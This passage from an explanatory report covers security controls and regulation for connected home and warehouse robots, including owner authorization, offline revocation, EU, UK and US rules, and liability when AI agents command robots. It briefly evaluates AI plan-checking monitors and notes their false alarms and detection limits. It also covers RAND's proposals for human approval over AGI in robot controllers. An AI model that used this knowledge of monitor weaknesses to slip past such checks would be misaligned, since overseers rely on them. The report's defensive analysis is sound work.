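An owner who had to approve every task, perhaps 40 a day, would probably start approving requests without reading them, and the approvals would then provide little protection. *Beyond OAuth* suggests treating the user's own precise request as the authorization, so that the user doesn't have to approve it again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes human approval for high-stakes actions, while software could handle routine ones. Warehouse orders arrive constantly, so software would have to approve nearly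 all of them, and an intruder who controlled that software could approve almost anything.

The computer's part of the work takes far less time than waiting for a person. Heydari Shahna and colleagues' gate took about half a millisecond in a typical case and under 2.6 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Automated monitoring can also be fast enough to intervene in some physical actions. An electric door lock takes around 500 milliseconds to move, and Zhan and colleagues' system confirmed commands in about a quarter of that time.

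Robots can only partly check permissions without an internet connection. *AGENTCAP* (2026) explains that a device can verify a signature without contacting the issuer. But it needs current information to find out whether the owner has since canceled the permission. A short expiry time limits the problem. If the parcel robot lost its connection just before the owner canceled the task, it could continue for at most ten minutes. The robot would need a clock that an intruder couldn't turn back and a record of used permissions that survived a restart.

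Choosing who holds the signing key involves a similar tradeoff. A manufacturer that holds a central key can restore access for an owner who loses a phone, but theft of that key puts the whole fleet at risk. If each owner holds a separate key, a theft affects only one home, but the manufacturer needs another way to restore access. A reset button on the robot would work, though anyone in the house could press it. For robots with hands, owner-held keys seem worth the extra trouble, with a second key required for the riskiest tasks.

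### Which controls have the best evidence?

The ranking below is based on how well each control addresses known failures and how thoroughly people have tested it. It is a judgment, because no study has compared all of these controls on the same robot fleet.

| Rank | Control | Evidence in its favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ownership checks in the cloud and on the broker | The lack of these checks exposed robots from three makers in 2026; Unitree's fix blocked the attack demonstrated on its robots | Stolen owner or administrator accounts |
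| 2 | Authentication on local connections, including SROS2, and signed updates | Researchers repeatedly found robots without these protections | Stolen keys and compromised programs that already have permission |
| 3 | Separate speed and force limits, and stop buttons | Established practice on industrial machines; they can work when the network fails | A humanoid may fall, and someone must reach the button |
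| 4 | Per-task authorization | Prototypes blocked every unauthorized action in their main tests | No known use in consumer robots; can't judge purpose |
| 5 | Staged updates and limits on fleet-wide commands | They limit how many robots one mistake or intruder can affect | Little evidence from robot fleets |
| 6 | Safety filters for humanoids | They can prevent collisions when the settings suit the situation | All seven filters failed in some chosen cases |
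| 7 | AI plan checkers | The best judge caught about 95% of harmful plans in one test | False alarms, and poor results with some models |

Geofences and local-only operation are harder to rank because their value depends heavily on the product. A geofence can keep a robot out of a bedroom if the robot reliably knows its own location, and local-only operation is useful if the owner can still get security fixes.

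The best choice of controls also depends on the robot. For a vacuum, the first two controls would address most of the known problems, and approving every cleaning run would be a nuisance for little benefit. A robot with hands can do so many things that general permission to use it is hard to justify. Its maker should add per-task authorization, even though the evidence for it comes from prototypes, and should keep the separate physical limits in case the authorization fails.

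## What do laws and standards require of connected robots?

The EU has the strictest security rules for connected robots, but most of them don't apply yet. From December 2026, companies that sell robots there must report attacks on their products, and a year later they will also have a general duty to make those products secure. The UK bans shared default passwords. The US has no general federal security rule for consumer robots, but it has stopped approving new foreign-made models of several kinds of mobile robot.

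The table gives the status of each rule on December 5, 2026. The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from a law firm's note, Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The other EU dates come from the texts of the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed parts of the AI Act. The dates for the US Cyber Trust Mark label and for US restrictions on new foreign robots come from *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) and Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*.

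| Rule | Status now | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply since September 11, 2026 | Most other duties on December 11, 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | An older directive still covers new machines | Replaces the directive on January 20, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Postponed | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, with matching rules for machinery by the same date |
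| UK product security rules | In force since April 29, 2024 | None scheduled in the rules themselves |
| California and Oregon device laws | In force since January 1, 2020 | None scheduled in the laws themselves |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary; no labeled products on sale | Comments on the proposed rules close on December 23, 2026 |
| US block on new foreign-made robots | In force since July 28, 2026 | Permission to update approved robots lasts until at least January 1, 2029 |

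### The EU's rules for devices and their cloud services

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. It also covers the maker's cloud service if the product needs that service to work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the act's official text, gives the example of cloud functions that let people control a smart home device remotely. The services that failed at DJI and Shark fit that description. The act doesn't regulate the rest of a maker's company network, where an intruder might look for an administrator's password.

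From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act bars makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and requires secure default settings, according to the text reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). Makers must also protect products against unauthorized access and provide security updates for a support period of normally at least five years. A message broker like DJI's would almost certainly break these rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

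For now, only the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply. NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page by Ireland's cybersecurity agency, explains that companies must report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, so a company that learns of a flaw from an honest researcher, as SharkNinja did, doesn't have to report it on that ground.

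Most robots already in people's homes will never have to meet the main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, explains that products sold before December 11, 2027 generally fall under the act only if someone substantially modifies them later. The exception is the reporting duty, which covers older products even after the maker stops supporting them, though makers don't have to search those products for problems.

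Until the main duties start, EU radio equipment rules provide some protection. Since August 2025, they have required internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. DJI began selling the Romo in Europe after that date, and the flaw still reached customers. The rules deal mainly with the device, whereas DJI's mistake was on its server.

### Machinery and AI

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create danger. A remote-controlled machine may respond only to its intended control units, and a lost connection must not make it dangerous. The open message channels on MiR's carriers would be hard to justify under these rules. Machines must also collect evidence of changes to their software.

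Autonomous mobile machines, such as warehouse carriers, must meet further requirements. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to remotely receive alerts from the machine and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisory function may allow only these actions, and the machine may not run while the function is off. The machine must also carry out its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. This limits what an intruder could do with a supervisor's account, though a fleet manager that assigns routes seems to be a separate system.

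Robot vacuums mostly fall outside the regulation, because it excludes household appliances that the EU's electrical or radio laws cover. It isn't clear whether a humanoid that does chores counts as a household appliance. If it does, its maker won't have to follow the regulation's rules on hostile commands, even though the robot could hurt someone much more easily than a vacuum could.

The AI Act originally set its own requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people. The July 2026 amendment moves these requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a further act the European Commission has yet to write. EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, describes the change in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as a reorganization of the duties and notes that its effect depends on what the Commission writes.

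A language model that chooses a robot's next chore may not count as high-risk in the European Union, which now specifies that AI intended only for convenience, automation or user assistance doesn't perform a safety function. The model could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so makers will probably argue about individual cases.

### The UK's three requirements

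The UK's rules for consumer devices are narrower but already apply in full. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, each device's password must be unique or chosen by the owner. The maker must also publish a way to report security flaws and state how long it will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

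The password rule deals with the weakness that Mirai exploited. It wouldn't have prevented the authorization failures at DJI, Shark or Unitree.

The UK will soon have two sets of machinery rules. The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland from January 20, according to a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, while Great Britain keeps its own 2008 regulations.

### A US label and two state laws

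The Cyber Trust Mark is a label that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is developing for connected household devices. A code on the label would link to information such as how long the maker promises security support. Under the FCC's proposal, makers would have to renew each product's certification every three years. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, products marketed to children and home security cameras, which create much the same privacy risk as robot vacuums with cameras.

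The FCC hopes the Cyber Trust Mark labeling program will encourage makers to give security a higher priority (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). DiMolfetta reported in October that Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hopes labeled products will reach shoppers within a year (2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). But the program is voluntary, so a maker with poor security can choose not to apply.

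State laws set loose security requirements for makers. California and Oregon require "reasonable" security features in connected devices. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, California accepts as reasonable either a unique factory password or a requirement that the user set a new one at first use. A maker could meet that condition and still leave one customer able to control another's robot.

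### Limits on foreign-made robots

The US restricts foreign robots based on where companies make them. In July, the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable national security risk. Almost any product that emits radio signals needs FCC authorization before it can go on sale, and new equipment on the list can't get it.

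The FCC's category of advanced robotic devices includes humanoids, quadrupeds and autonomous mobile robots, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. A device must meet several conditions to qualify, one of which is the ability to move around or avoid obstacles. A robot vacuum can do both, so whether a particular model counts depends on the other conditions.

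The rule applies to every foreign country, but observers widely see it as aimed at China, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains. The government's reasons included possible hacking and supply chain risks, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Senators from both parties have also proposed banning federal purchases of Chinese-made ground robots.

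The FCC's rule doesn't remove any robots from use. Companies can still import and sell models the FCC approved earlier, as DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) notes. Makers of new models can seek an exemption from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security, but they must commit to moving production to the US. *Covered List Roundup*, an October alert by the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC has granted its first robotics waiver, which allows hardware changes to an already approved product.

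The country where a robot is made is a poor guide to whether its software is secure. The Vision 60, with its open control page, comes from a company in Philadelphia. The rule makes more sense as protection against a government that might order its own companies to misuse their access, but it leaves robots already in use connected to their makers' servers. If the FCC let the permission for updates expire in 2029, owners would also lose security fixes for robots they could still legally use.

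The EU has no equivalent ban on foreign robots. However, the Cyber Resilience Act lets member countries restrict suppliers for nontechnical reasons, so a national government could introduce one.

### What robot safety standards cover

Industry standards are usually voluntary, but a maker that follows an officially recognized one is presumed to meet the corresponding EU requirements. The standards addressed accidents first and cybersecurity later.

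| Standard | Robots covered | Treatment of hostile or mistaken commands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, revised in 2025 | Industrial robots and the work areas around them | Covers cyberattacks as far as they affect safety |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse carriers | Concentrates on detecting people and stopping safely, whatever the order |
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Personal-care robots, such as mobile servants and wearable supports | Covers wrong decisions by the robot but says little about deliberate attacks |
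| IEC 60335-1, 2020 edition | Household appliances, including robot vacuums | Has requirements for appliances that people control over public networks |
| ISO 25785-1, in development | Industrial robots that must actively balance, including humanoids | Not settled until publication |

The planned humanoid standard must cover robots that may fall when they lose power, a problem most older standards did not have to address. Its first part covers only industrial robots, so a humanoid for the home will need other rules.

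These standards protect best against a mistaken command when it would cause a collision, because the robot should stop for a person no matter who sent the command. They don't treat a safe movement as a hazard just because its purpose is bad, so a carrier robot that delivers the wrong shelf can still comply fully.

### RAND's proposals and their costs

Vermeer and colleagues propose going much further than current law. They start with the principle that a robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires. Under their proposal, a robot that doesn't need hands wouldn't have them, and a maker would have to justify any added capability to a regulator.

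The table lists their main examples. The costs and gaps in the last column are mostly an assessment based on how today's robots work.

| Proposal | Purpose | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates only through a wired connection at an authorized charging station | Stop anyone from changing a robot's software while it works, and make sure it gets regular fixes | The station has to get the update from somewhere, so a compromised update server could still reach the robot |
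| Block wireless signals except from authorized sources, such as an encrypted channel for a human controller | Prevent hijacking | A strict version would rule out many phone apps and nearly all control by AI agents |
| Require a receiver for remote safe shutdown | Move a faulty robot away from people and critical sites, then to a safe place | Someone who stole the shutdown key could stop many robots |
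| Keep AGI out of robot controllers, and don't let it build or download one without human approval | Prevent unpredictable behavior and reprogramming | A model in the cloud could still choose the robot's actions |
| Limit speed, range of motion and torque | Reduce injuries and damage | The robot can do fewer jobs |
| Ban robots from exceptionally critical places, such as military command centers and the Oval Office | Prevent spying and sabotage | People have to do the cleaning and carrying |

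The last ban would cover robot vacuums, which Vermeer and colleagues would otherwise allow in most homes and offices with few rules. They would also ban weapons on civilian robots, and they suggest that robots announce their location and status to people and machines nearby.

Vermeer and colleagues concede that a government could adopt few, if any, broad restrictions without economic cost. The abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands are often the ones its owner bought it for. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, because malicious builders would ignore them, honest companies might follow their wording but avoid their intent, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines. They propose a dedicated authority that would weigh these costs for each setting, and they offer aviation regulators as an imperfect model.

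The wired-update proposal seems the hardest to justify for home robots. It would slow urgent fixes for any robot that stays away from its charger, and a working signature check already blocks most of the tampering the proposal is meant to stop. Limits on speed and force, which don't depend on checking commands, are much easier to justify.

### Who answers for an agent's command?

None of these rules settles who is responsible when an AI agent commands a rented robot. Suppose a company's agent books a humanoid robot for a shop opening and steers it into a visitor. The agent has no legal identity and can't be sued, but the visitor could sue the company, the rental firm, the robot's maker or the agent's developer. A court would have to apply general rules on negligence, contracts and defective products.

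The law is clearest on contracts. Nearly every US state recognizes agreements that software makes on a person's behalf, so the customer probably couldn't avoid the rental terms by blaming the agent. But a rental contract mostly covers who pays if the robot breaks, not what an injured stranger can claim or from whom.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes companies liable for defects without proof of negligence. A maker stays liable even if an intruder's actions contributed to the harm. An injured person would have a harder case if the robot worked as designed and obeyed a valid but foolish command, because they would have to show that the agent's software was defective or that its user was careless. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

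It may also be hard to prove who gave the command, since a server that receives only a token can't distinguish an owner from an agent. The Machinery Regulation requires certain autonomous machines to keep data on safety-related software decisions for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. The regulation also defines a supervisor as a person, which suggests its drafters didn't expect an AI agent in that role. It mainly imposes duties on makers, though, so it doesn't specify whether a customer may leave an agent in charge.

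### Must a maker be able to stop its whole fleet?

No rule described here requires a maker to be able to halt every robot it has sold. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because it requires machines designed to work together to have stop controls that can also stop related equipment if leaving it running would be dangerous. That requirement fits a group of carriers and conveyors in one warehouse better than a million vacuums in separate homes, which the regulation mostly excludes.

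Authorities can order a maker to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous product. The Machinery Regulation gives the maker a "reasonable period" to comply, which is more suitable for fixing a faulty brake than for stopping a takeover in progress. RAND's shutdown receivers would work faster, but Vermeer and colleagues don't specify who could order a whole fleet to stop.

A law requiring a fleet-wide stop would need exceptions, and the stop command would need strong protection. Stopping every robot vacuum for a day would do little harm, but stopping every hospital delivery robot could delay medicine. An intruder who gained control of the command could cause the same disruption. The case for requiring a fleet-wide stop is still fairly good for vacuums, because owners may not notice a problem and the maker may be the only party that can reach every vacuum. For hospital and warehouse robots, letting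 staff at each site control the stop seems safer.
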